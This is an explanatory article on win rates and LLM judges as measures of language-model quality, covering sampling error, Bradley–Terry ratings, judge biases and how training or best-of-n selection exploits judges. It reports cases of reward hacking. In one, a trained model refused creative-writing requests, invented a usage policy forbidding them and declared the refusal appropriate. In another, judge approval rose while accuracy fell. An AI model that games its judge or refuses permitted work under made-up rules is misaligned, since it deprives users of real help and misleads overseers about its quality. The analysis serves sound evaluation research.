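# Win rates as a measure of language model quality when judges can be exploited

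## What a win rate is and how it is measured

A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers a language model's answer to a fixed baseline model's answer. Much of what people ask of chatbots, such as a letter, advice or an explanation, has no answer key for a program to check replies against, but a judge can usually still say which of two replies is better. Developers also use this kind of judgment to train the model, which makes its win rate hard to interpret.

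A March 2026 paper by Liu, Yu and colleagues, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, shows the difficulty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to earn high scores from an automatic judge, and its scores rose during training. They then tested it on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark judged by a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its win rate against the baseline, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 36.4% for a Llama-3.1 model almost nine times the size of the 8B model.

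Training had taught the small model to produce a kind of text that automatic judges overrate. No one could have known this from the win rate alone, because excellent writing could have produced the same numbers. When Liu and colleagues read about a hundred of the model's outputs, they found the same routine throughout: the model refused the request, made up a usage policy that forbade it, and added a note declaring the refusal appropriate. Many papers call this reward hacking. The more exact term is judge exploitation, meaning a rise in a judge's approval without a matching rise in the gold measure. The gold measure is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, such as a known correct answer or the verdict of a much stronger judge.

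### The definition and its sampling error

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the win rate as an average taken three times over. Draw a prompt x, draw an answer y from the tested model, draw an answer y₀ from the baseline, and take the probability that the judge prefers y:

win rate = E over x, y and y₀ of P(judge prefers y to y₀, given x)

A win rate depends on the prompts, model, baseline and judge, and changing any of them can change it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) points out two convenient properties: a model compared with itself scores 50%, and if the model and baseline swap places, the new score is 100% minus the old one. A win rate does not measure the size of an improvement, because a model scores 100% whenever the judge prefers all of its answers, even if each is only slightly better than the baseline's.

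A model that wins 483 of 805 comparisons has a win rate of 60%. The standard error of a proportion p over n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 805), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, on either side of the win rate, from 56.6% to 63.4%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many prompts.

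The interval covers only how much the result would change with a different sample of prompts of the same kind. It does not cover errors that the judge makes consistently. If a judge favors long answers and the tested model writes long answers, more prompts will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

### From win rates to ratings

A win rate against one baseline is awkward when there are hundreds of models to rank and no two of them have met the same opponents. Public leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, which gives each competitor a single strength θ and assumes that

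P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Only differences in strength affect the model's predictions. The model is fitted by logistic regression, which treats each comparison as one observation and finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that the published numbers are these strengths, rescaled and shifted to resemble Elo ratings in chess. This does not change any of the predictions.

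On the Elo scale, a win probability p corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). For the 60% in the example, this is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, with a sampling interval of roughly 46 to 95 points. The same formula can be used to convert rating differences on a leaderboard into win probabilities. In a sample table of 2025 models that accompanies LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind one such leaderboard, the first model has 1124 points and the tenth has 1061. The 63-point gap means voters would prefer the first to the tenth about 59% of the time.

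To stay this simple, the model makes the strong assumption that the win rates of A over B and B over C determine the win rate of A over C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C about 78% of the time, as Zhang and Ranganath note. Real preferences may not follow this rule. Judges may prefer A's answers to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's, and no assignment of a single strength to each model can represent that cycle. Ratings therefore depend on an assumption that is not needed for a win rate against a named baseline, which is a plain average.

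### Who does the judging

The best-known human judges are the visitors to Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later took the name LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the rankings. The site needs Bradley–Terry ratings because it has no fixed set of prompts and no fixed baseline. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April, requires a model to collect at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Against opponents of about equal strength and known rating, 1,000 votes determine a model's rating to within about 20 points either way.

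Gathering votes on that scale is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to compare this week's version of a model with last week's. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied a cheaper substitute, the LLM judge, which is a language model that reads a question and one or two answers and returns a score or a preference. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. The judge can compare two models' answers or grade a single answer, but grading single answers produces an average score rather than a win rate.

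AlpacaEval 2.0 is closer to the textbook definition. It has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge returns a probability of preferring the tested model's answer, and Dubois and colleagues average these probabilities.

The Arena team built Arena-Hard to separate strong models with harder questions. They sorted 200,000 user queries into more than 4,000 topics, had language models grade the queries on criteria such as specificity and required expertise, and drew two prompts from each of the 250 best topics. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and chooses among five verdicts from "much better" to "much worse". The benchmark uses a Bradley–Terry fit to estimate each model's strength from its 1,000 verdicts, and reports that strength as a win rate against the baseline. In 2024 a full run cost about $25.

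| Benchmark | Prompts | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | whatever visitors type | none; models meet in changing pairs | the visitor |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | none for single grading; otherwise the other model | GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard-V2 | 500 hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts | o3-mini for the hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 |

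LLM judges have well-documented biases, including position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three LLM judges on pairs of very similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. Position bias is the easiest of these biases to handle, since a benchmark can swap or randomise the order.

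Length bias is a preference for longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful. Dubois and colleagues took one model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and changed nothing but an instruction to be concise or to be detailed. Its AlpacaEval win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. That is a swing of 41 points on a benchmark whose sampling error is about 3, which gives an idea of how little the error bars reveal about the judge. (AlpacaEval has since added a correction for length.)

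Style bias is similar, in that lists, headings or a confident tone can improve an answer's verdict without any change in its content. Judges may also favour their own writing. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, though Zheng and colleagues thought their sample was too small to show whether this was a real preference.

The failure that matters most for training is plainer than any of these. Sometimes a judge accepts an answer that is wrong. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 took an incorrect answer for a correct one in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in front of it the count fell to 3. Today's judges are far better at mathematics, but the quantity is still the one to watch, and it has a name, the false-positive rate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) defines it as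 the probability that the judge accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. If a model is correct with probability a, and the judge accepts correct answers at a rate T and wrong ones at a rate F, then

approval = a × T + (1 − a) × F

Approval can therefore rise because accuracy, a, rises, or because the false-positive rate, F, rises without any rise in a. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports an example of the second case, in which a very small model was trained on school mathematics problems against a judge that saw no reference answers. The judge's acceptance of the model's answers to unseen problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer at the end of training, it must also have accepted wrong answers amounting to 66% of all answers. Since 75% of all answers were wrong, the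 false-positive rate was at least 88%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 36% at the start.

These are acceptance rates, not win rates, because the judge saw one answer at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the equivalent of a false positive is the judge picking the worse of two answers, and the same arithmetic applies.

### How verdicts become a training signal

The model being trained is called the policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. Several methods can train a policy towards answers that a judge prefers.

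The older method uses a reward model. Developers collect comparisons, usually from people, and train a network to score individual answers so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts, by the Bradley–Terry formula, which one people preferred. Reinforcement learning then samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, commonly with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Zhang and Ranganath show that this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, amounts to maximising a transformed win rate if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds.

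An LLM judge can replace the reward model. Many recent experiments combine one with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several answers (eight in both Wang's experiments and those of Liu and colleagues), and the judge scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. If the judge accepts two of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.

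If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it still gets +1.73, because the algorithm uses only the judge's scores. Whatever feature persuaded the judge becomes a little more common in the next round, where answers with that feature are again compared with answers without it. When all eight answers receive the same score, they have no effect on training, so the model learns only from prompts where the judge's scores differ, whether or not those scores are correct.

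Liu and colleagues used a pairwise judge in the same scheme. They rewarded each answer with its win rate against the other seven in its group, so training optimized the win rate directly. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took roughly six times as long as with a judge that scores answers one at a time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. The pairs may come from people or from a judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a single model writes the candidate answers, judges them and is then trained with DPO on its own verdicts.

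Best-of-n selection involves no training. The model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the judge scores highest. This also exerts selection pressure, which is how strongly a process favours answers the judge scores highly. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, independently of one another, and the model cannot solve a particular prompt. The chance that the judge accepts at least one of sixteen attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, compared with 10% for a single attempt. The judge's error rate per answer has not changed, but on such prompts its approval of the selected answer is now very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

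It therefore matters a good deal whether a reported win rate comes from a training judge, whose verdicts served as the reward, or a held-out judge, which is used only in the evaluation. For the refusing writer, the training judge was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had trained to imitate the verdicts and reasoning of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The larger model, which served as the gold measure, also gave the refusals high marks, possibly because the smaller one had learned from it. GPT-4.1 had no such connection with the training, and it also preferred the refusals. Exploitation transfers when answers that fool one judge also fool another that the policy never trained against.

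### Where win rates are in use in 2026

Judge-based scores are still in regular use. Arena now runs separate rankings for text, web development, search, documents, vision, agents, and image and video generation and editing, and it sells evaluations to companies. Model developers test unreleased models there under codenames. Arena's policy lets them try several variants before a release and gives them conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models. By the site's own account, human votes help select models as well as measure them. Under its former name, LMArena, it told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and "which ones get released".

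The main result of the March 2026 study by Liu and colleagues came from Arena-Hard-V2. LLM judges also serve as rewards where nobody has written a program to check the answer, as Wang noted in October. Win-rate statistics are also used outside chat. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) compares trajectories, the records of whole attempts at a task. It turns each preference into a fraction of a win between 0 and 1 and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the fractions, with the plain success rate as a comparison.

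People who accept these mechanics still draw three different conclusions. Some think the win rate is the right measure for open-ended work and that a case like the refusing writer calls for a better judge. More sceptical people think a judge's verdict is evidence only as long as nobody selects models on it, so a better judge only delays the problem. Others would rather measure quality by outcomes, such as whether the code runs or the answer matches a known solution, and avoid using verdicts where they can. Much of the disagreement is factual and concerns how far training exploits a judge, whether a second judge or a crowd of voters can detect this exploitation, whether corrections work, and whether outcome measures are any more reliable under the same pressure.

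## The case for win rate as the central measure

The best argument for treating the win rate as the right measure of open-ended work is a theorem by Zhang and Ranganath. Preference training uses prompts, pairs of answers, and a label that marks the preferred answer in each pair. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate and its close variants are the only ways of scoring a model that respect this data.

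### The theorem

They define an evaluation as any rule that takes a model, a distribution of prompts, a baseline and a judge's preferences, and returns a number. They require it to have two properties.

The first condition, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt and the model and the baseline each give one fixed answer to it. If p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, the score must be h(p) for some strictly increasing function h. Without this condition, a model could score well even if the judge rarely preferred its answer.

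The second property is prevalence-consistency. If a model behaves like model 1 with probability a and like model 2 with probability b, its score must be a times model 1's score plus b times model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of baselines. Each answer then counts in proportion to how often the model writes it.

The proof combines the two. Any model is a mixture of simple models that each give one fixed answer, and prompts and baselines break down in the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore turns the score into a weighted sum over single cases, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each case as h(p). The result is

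score = E over x, y and y₀ of h(P(judge prefers y to y₀, given x))

With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Suppose that for 80% of a model's answers to a prompt, the judge prefers the answer to the baseline's with probability 0.9, and for the other 20%, with probability 0.2. The model's win rate on that prompt is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%.

Ranking accuracy, a common alternative, is the share of stored answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. It violates prevalence-consistency because the model may rarely write either answer. A model that writes the preferred answer 2% of the time, the rejected one 1% of the time, and something worse than both 97% of the time has perfect ranking accuracy on that pair. DPO, which trains on stored pairs, has the same weakness. Zhang and Ranganath show that its loss can improve while the win rate falls.

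Average reward, the mean score r that a reward model gives, also has this defect when developers compute it on stored answers. It is a better measure when computed on the model's own answers, but only under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the log-odds of preferring y to y₀ equal r(y) − r(y₀). Average reward is then a win rate with h set to the log-odds, shifted by a constant. If preferences are cyclic, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the assumption fails and average reward no longer summarises the preferences in the data.

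The theorem depends heavily on the requirement about mixtures, which not everyone will accept. Someone who cares mainly about a model's worst answers would want one dangerous answer in a thousand to outweigh many good ones, and a pure worst-case score violates prevalence-consistency. The theorem also applies only to preference data. It rules out other summaries of the same verdicts, but it gives no reason to ignore extra information such as an answer key or a program's test results.

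### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem takes the judge's preferences as given. It holds for any judge, even one that always prefers the answer with more commas, so it cannot show that GPT-4.1 or a crowd of website visitors has the preferences a developer cares about.

For each of two public datasets, Zhang and Ranganath trained a judge, relabelled the data with its verdicts, and used it to compute the final win rates, so its preferences were correct by definition. They also trained imperfect judges that agreed with it 80% to 85% of the time. Policies trained on the true judge did not do consistently better than policies trained on the imperfect ones, and how well the optimization succeeded mattered more. This is mildly reassuring about moderate errors in a judge, at least for the 2.8-billion-parameter model they used.

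Someone who holds this view can accept the case of the refusing writer without giving up the win rate. The 89.6% was an accurate report of what GPT-4.1 preferred, and the mistake was to read it as a report of what people would prefer. The size of that mistake has a simple form:

judge's win rate − people's win rate = E over x, y and y₀ of [P(judge prefers y) − P(people prefer y)]

The error comes from GPT-4.1's verdicts, so replacing their average with some other summary would not remove it. The remedy is a judge whose preferences are closer to people's. How well this argument defends win rate depends on how close a judge can get.

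### How closely judges track people

Early evidence on using language models as judges was encouraging. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models to the MT-Bench questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When GPT-4 and a participant disagreed, the researchers showed the participant GPT-4's reasoning. Participants called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

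Model rankings agreed even more closely. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues compared how AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena ranked 38 models and found a rank correlation of 0.94, which rose to 0.98 when they corrected for response length.

Recent figures are lower and more varied. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models judge 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models. Each comparison already had a human vote. They measured agreement on single verdicts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They measured agreement on rankings with Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many of the 36 pairs of models the judge and the voters put in the same order.

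| Judge | Kappa with the voters | Pairs of models in the voters' order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 21 |

The kappas understate how well the judges agree with people. Han and Kim kept only votes that picked a winner but allowed the judges to call ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. Single votes are also noisy. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A will match a random voter 70% of the time, while two random voters will match each other only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) shows this pattern in a study of written arguments, where two people agreed on 56% of comparisons and the LLM judge matched the majority on 72%.

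The models being compared are also closer in quality than they used to be, so few comparisons between today's leading models are easy to judge. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time when two models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. Their six models differed widely, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant.

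Noise cannot explain everything, though, because over many comparisons it averages out. On the 23 pairs of models where voters had a clear favourite, Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite 22 times. Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 of those pairs and was right on seven. A developer without human votes would have had no way to know which sort of judge they were using. The larger Claude models also tracked voters less well than the small one, so a more capable judge is not automatically a closer match to people. (Han and Kim note that agreeing with voters is not the same as being correct.)

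Some of the differences between LLM judges and people are systematic. In September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. Han and Kim note that when all twelve judges in the study chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. *DSArena* (2026), which tests models on data science, found that three LLM judges matched human votes on 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. The judges gave more weight to statistical justification, while people gave more weight to clear visual presentation, and the resulting rankings agreed only loosely. Agreement can be much higher on other tasks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), an LLM judge's scores for caregiving conversations matched the human majority's preference on 81.3% of 400 comparisons.

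The best evidence for repairing the judge comes from judges trained on human votes. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising inside chatbot answers, an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences beat the pooled vote of eight judges without that training. Arena has done this on a much larger scale with AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of its visitors' votes. It predicts votes on text answers 8–10% more accurately than the LLM judges Arena tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Arena also trained a version on votes through April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its ranking of those models correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and it always picked the better of two models when their true ratings differed by more than 15 points.

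### What a correlation across existing models leaves out

AutoEval's result is strong evidence about ordinary new releases, but much weaker evidence about a model trained to score well with AutoEval. The judge's error is an average over the tested model's answers, and a correlation study estimates it for the models in the study. Training a model on the judge changes its answers, so the average error can change too.

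Answer length is the standard example of a feature that models can exploit. Among models not trained on the judge, longer answers may well tend to be better, and a judge that relies on length will rank those models correctly. Dubois and colleagues warned that such a feature can stop predicting human preferences once developers start optimizing for the metric. A new model can learn to write longer answers that are no better, while the ranking of the older models and the commonly quoted correlation with human preferences stay the same.

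Adding the new model to the study would barely lower the correlation, even if the judge badly misranked that model, which is the one the developer wants to know about. Suppose a judge and the voters rank 38 models identically, and a 39th is added that the voters place 20th and the judge places first. The rank correlation drops only from 1 to 0.96, despite an error of 19 places on the new model. If the voters placed it last, the correlation would still be 0.85.

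Training also uses the judge on harder comparisons than a leaderboard does. A leaderboard compares different models, sometimes of very different quality, while GRPO compares several answers from the same policy. Those answers are probably at least as close in quality as answers from evenly matched models, and GPT-4 and people agreed only 70% of the time when comparing such models.

A judge can often agree with humans on single comparisons and still rank models poorly. A copy of AlpacaEval's documentation, ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, compares several automatic judges with the majority of human annotators. One GPT-4 judge matched the majority 69.2% of the time, a single human 65.7%, and a rule that always picked the longest answer 62.2%. Yet the longest-answer rule's ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, although nine models are too few for a reliable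 figure. The documentation advises against using AlpacaEval in place of human evaluation for decisions such as whether to release a model.

### Limits that exist without exploitation

Some problems, such as the choice of baseline, would remain even if no one trained on the judge and its preferences matched people's exactly. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. Suppose A actually beats C only 55% of the time. There is no cycle, since A beats B and both beat C. But with C as the baseline, B scores 70% and A scores 55%, so B ranks above A even though A beats B head to head.

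Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive preferences among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they found no cycles between whole models, but only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of which of the 20 was the baseline. On individual prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences among three models contradicted one another in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the models were close in quality. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences did so in 21% to 23% of cases.

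Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the results, which raised the rank correlation with Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. This takes many comparisons, so they also propose matching each new model with opponents near its own level. On a 20-model leaderboard, that means about five opponents instead of 19. Zhang and Ranganath argue from theory that if Bradley–Terry holds, the policy with the highest win rate against one baseline also has the highest win rate against every other. If it does not hold, a win rate is still meaningful, but only as a comparison with the named baseline.

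A badly matched baseline also wastes comparisons. AlpacaEval's first version compared models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-4 beat it 95.3% of the time. That left less than five percentage points for all later improvements. A rise from 95% to 96% corresponds to about 41 Elo points, compared with about 7 for a rise from 50% to 51%, so small sampling errors near the top hide large differences between models. AlpacaEval 2.0 changed the baseline to GPT-4 Turbo.

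A very strong baseline can make a ranking less accurate. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models in turn as the baseline on Arena-Hard-V2. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all its rivals on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to tell which rival was better. Using o3 as the baseline gave the least accurate ranking of the 22, and the weakest models also made poor baselines. The choice of baseline affected the results about as much as the choice of judge. Averaged over all 22 baselines, the Kendall correlation with Arena's human ranking was only 0.48, meaning the two rankings put about 74% of model pairs in the same order.

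Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline from the middle of the field, or direct comparison when there are only two or three models. Even then, a benchmark may have too few prompts to separate close competitors. When one model is better on 55% of the prompts where two models' results differ, a standard test needs 617 such prompts to detect the advantage. To yield that many, a benchmark needs about 1,372 prompts with o3 as the baseline and about 1,012 with the best baseline.

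The last difficulty is that a win rate ignores the margin of each win. The choice of the function h in the theorem can partly address this. Suppose judges prefer model A's answer to a baseline's with probability 0.6 on every prompt, and model B's answer to the same baseline's with probability 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57.5%. With h set to the log-odds, B scores higher, 0.78 to 0.41, because log-odds give more weight to near-certain preferences. Both scores satisfy the theorem, so a developer has to choose between them on other grounds.

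No choice of h can recover the size of an improvement once every judge prefers the new answer. Graded verdicts such as "slightly better" and "much better" do carry that information. In simulations by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, using the grades cut the number of prompts needed to detect a small difference from 1,143 to 930, at an average baseline. This reduction depends on the grades being accurate, and a judge can be wrong about how much better an answer is as well as about which answer is better.

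## The case that a judge's verdict loses meaning once models are selected on it

A favourable verdict is evidence of quality as long as answers earn it mostly by being good. Selection adds another explanation for the verdict, because we see only the answers that the judge scored highly. The sceptical view of win rates rests on this point, which is a version of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Best-of-n selection is simple enough to show exactly how much weaker the evidence becomes.

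### A win rate that does not depend on the judge

Let a model write n + 1 answers to one prompt. Set one aside at random and keep whichever of the other n the judge scores highest. The kept answer loses to the one set aside only if that one has the highest score of all n + 1. All the answers are independent draws from the same model, so each is equally likely to be the top one, and the chance of a loss is 1/(n + 1). Under the same judge, then, best-of-n selection beats a single fresh answer at a rate of

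win rate = n / (n + 1)

For n = 16, the win rate is 94%. The derivation doesn't depend on what the judge measures, so the result is the same for a judge with excellent taste, one that counts commas, and one that computes a meaningless number from the letters of the answer. The 94% therefore provides no information beyond the value of n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound on the win rate, because ties count as half a win. If a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, its win rate cannot exceed 75%. The formula is accurate when the model rarely repeats an answer and the judge's scores rarely tie, which is generally true of long open-ended answers scored on a fine scale.

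A public benchmark compares the model with an outside baseline, so the figure differs. Selection still inflates it, just as sixteen attempts raised the chance of accepting a wrong answer from 10% to 81%.

Selection also moves the model away from its original behaviour. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below the selected one. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, so

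KL = log n + (n − 1) × E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and even n = 60,000 gives only about 10. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, too, is an upper bound, and it again does not depend on the judge's quality.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that best-of-n sampling achieves essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate against the original model and divergence from it. A model can therefore reach a very high win rate with only a modest change, and the small size of that change is not evidence that the improvement is real.

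### How much of the gain is real

The true win rate depends on how closely the judge's scores track quality, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose that, among a model's answers to a prompt, judge score and true quality are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation r. The selected answer has score M, the largest of n standard normal draws. Its quality is r·M + √(1 − r²)·Z, where Z is independent standard normal noise. A fresh answer's quality is one more standard normal draw, so the difference between the two has mean r·M and variance 2 − r². Averaging over M gives

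true win rate = E over M of Φ(r·M / √(2 − r²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

| n | Win rate under the judge | True win rate, r = 0.8 | True win rate, r = 0.5 | True win rate, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 65% | 50% |
| 16 | 94% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.6% | 97% | 85% | 50% |

A correlation of 0.5 is not an unusually bad case. In this model, it means the judge picks the better of two random answers 67% of the time, about the rate at which LLM judges matched human votes in the data-science benchmark DSArena. (Votes are noisy, so those judges may track quality somewhat better than the figure suggests.)

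Statisticians call the gap between apparent and true gains the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives its size on the judge's own scale. If V is the variance of the judge's error and λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, the selected answer's score overstates its quality by an average of

√(V(1 − λ)) × mₙ

where mₙ is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, about 1.77 for n = 16. In the model above λ equals r². With r = 0.5, three quarters of the selected answer's apparent lead over an average answer is error. With r = 0.8 the share is 36%.

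The same thing happens when developers choose among versions of a model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for proposed changes to a model, and finds that accepting only the changes that appear to help can make the overstatement worse. For example, if a change lowers the true score by one point and the measurement has a standard error of one point, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is on average 1.53 points too high, so a loss of one point appears as a gain of about half a point.

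Retesting the accepted version on fresh prompts would reveal this mistake, because the sampling noise would be different, but it would not reveal a consistent bias in the judge.

### Why the real case can be worse

In the normal model, more selection always improves the chosen answer whenever r is above zero. This result is optimistic because it assumes that the judge's scores track quality as well at the extremes as in the middle. In practice, researchers measure the correlation on ordinary answers, while selection moves the model towards the answers that the judge overrates most.

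The published correlation may not be the relevant one. A judge can agree well with a gold measure across a whole dataset by recognising which prompts are easy, but best-of-n depends on how well it distinguishes between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

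A judge that does separate ordinary answers well can still fail under selection. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad, but attractive to the judge | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

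Over the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.88, which most developers would be glad to have. Best-of-n selection with this judge gives the following results:

| n | Average quality | True win rate against one fresh answer | Win rate under the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 67% | 73% |
| 16 | 0.76 | 55% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.47 | 11% | 96% |

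Selection helps at first by replacing mediocre answers with good ones, but after that it mostly replaces good answers with bad ones. The judge's win rate keeps rising throughout. The judge's scores for the three answers stay the same, and only how often the candidates include the bad answer changes.

The decline is fast because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it was before, a general fact used in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). A flaw present in 2% of ordinary answers can appear in up to 32% of the selected answers when n = 16, and in this example it appears in 28%. In a validation study on ordinary answers, the flaw would be too rare to lower the correlation much.

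### Heavy-tailed error and divergence penalties

Reinforcement learning usually penalizes a policy in proportion to its KL divergence from the starting model, in the hope that a policy that stays close will keep writing the kind of answer the judge scores reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely, depending on how the judge's largest errors are distributed.

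They model the judge's score as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting model, but with average quality no better than that model's.

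The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above some level t to c/t. Each of those answers scores more than t, so together they raise the average score by roughly c or more. As t increases, these answers become less frequent and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 by scoring above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the original model. Scoring above 100,000 in one answer in 10,000 gives the same increase and requires only about 0.002 nats. If scores were normally distributed, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require at least 50 nats, so a penalty on the divergence would prevent it.

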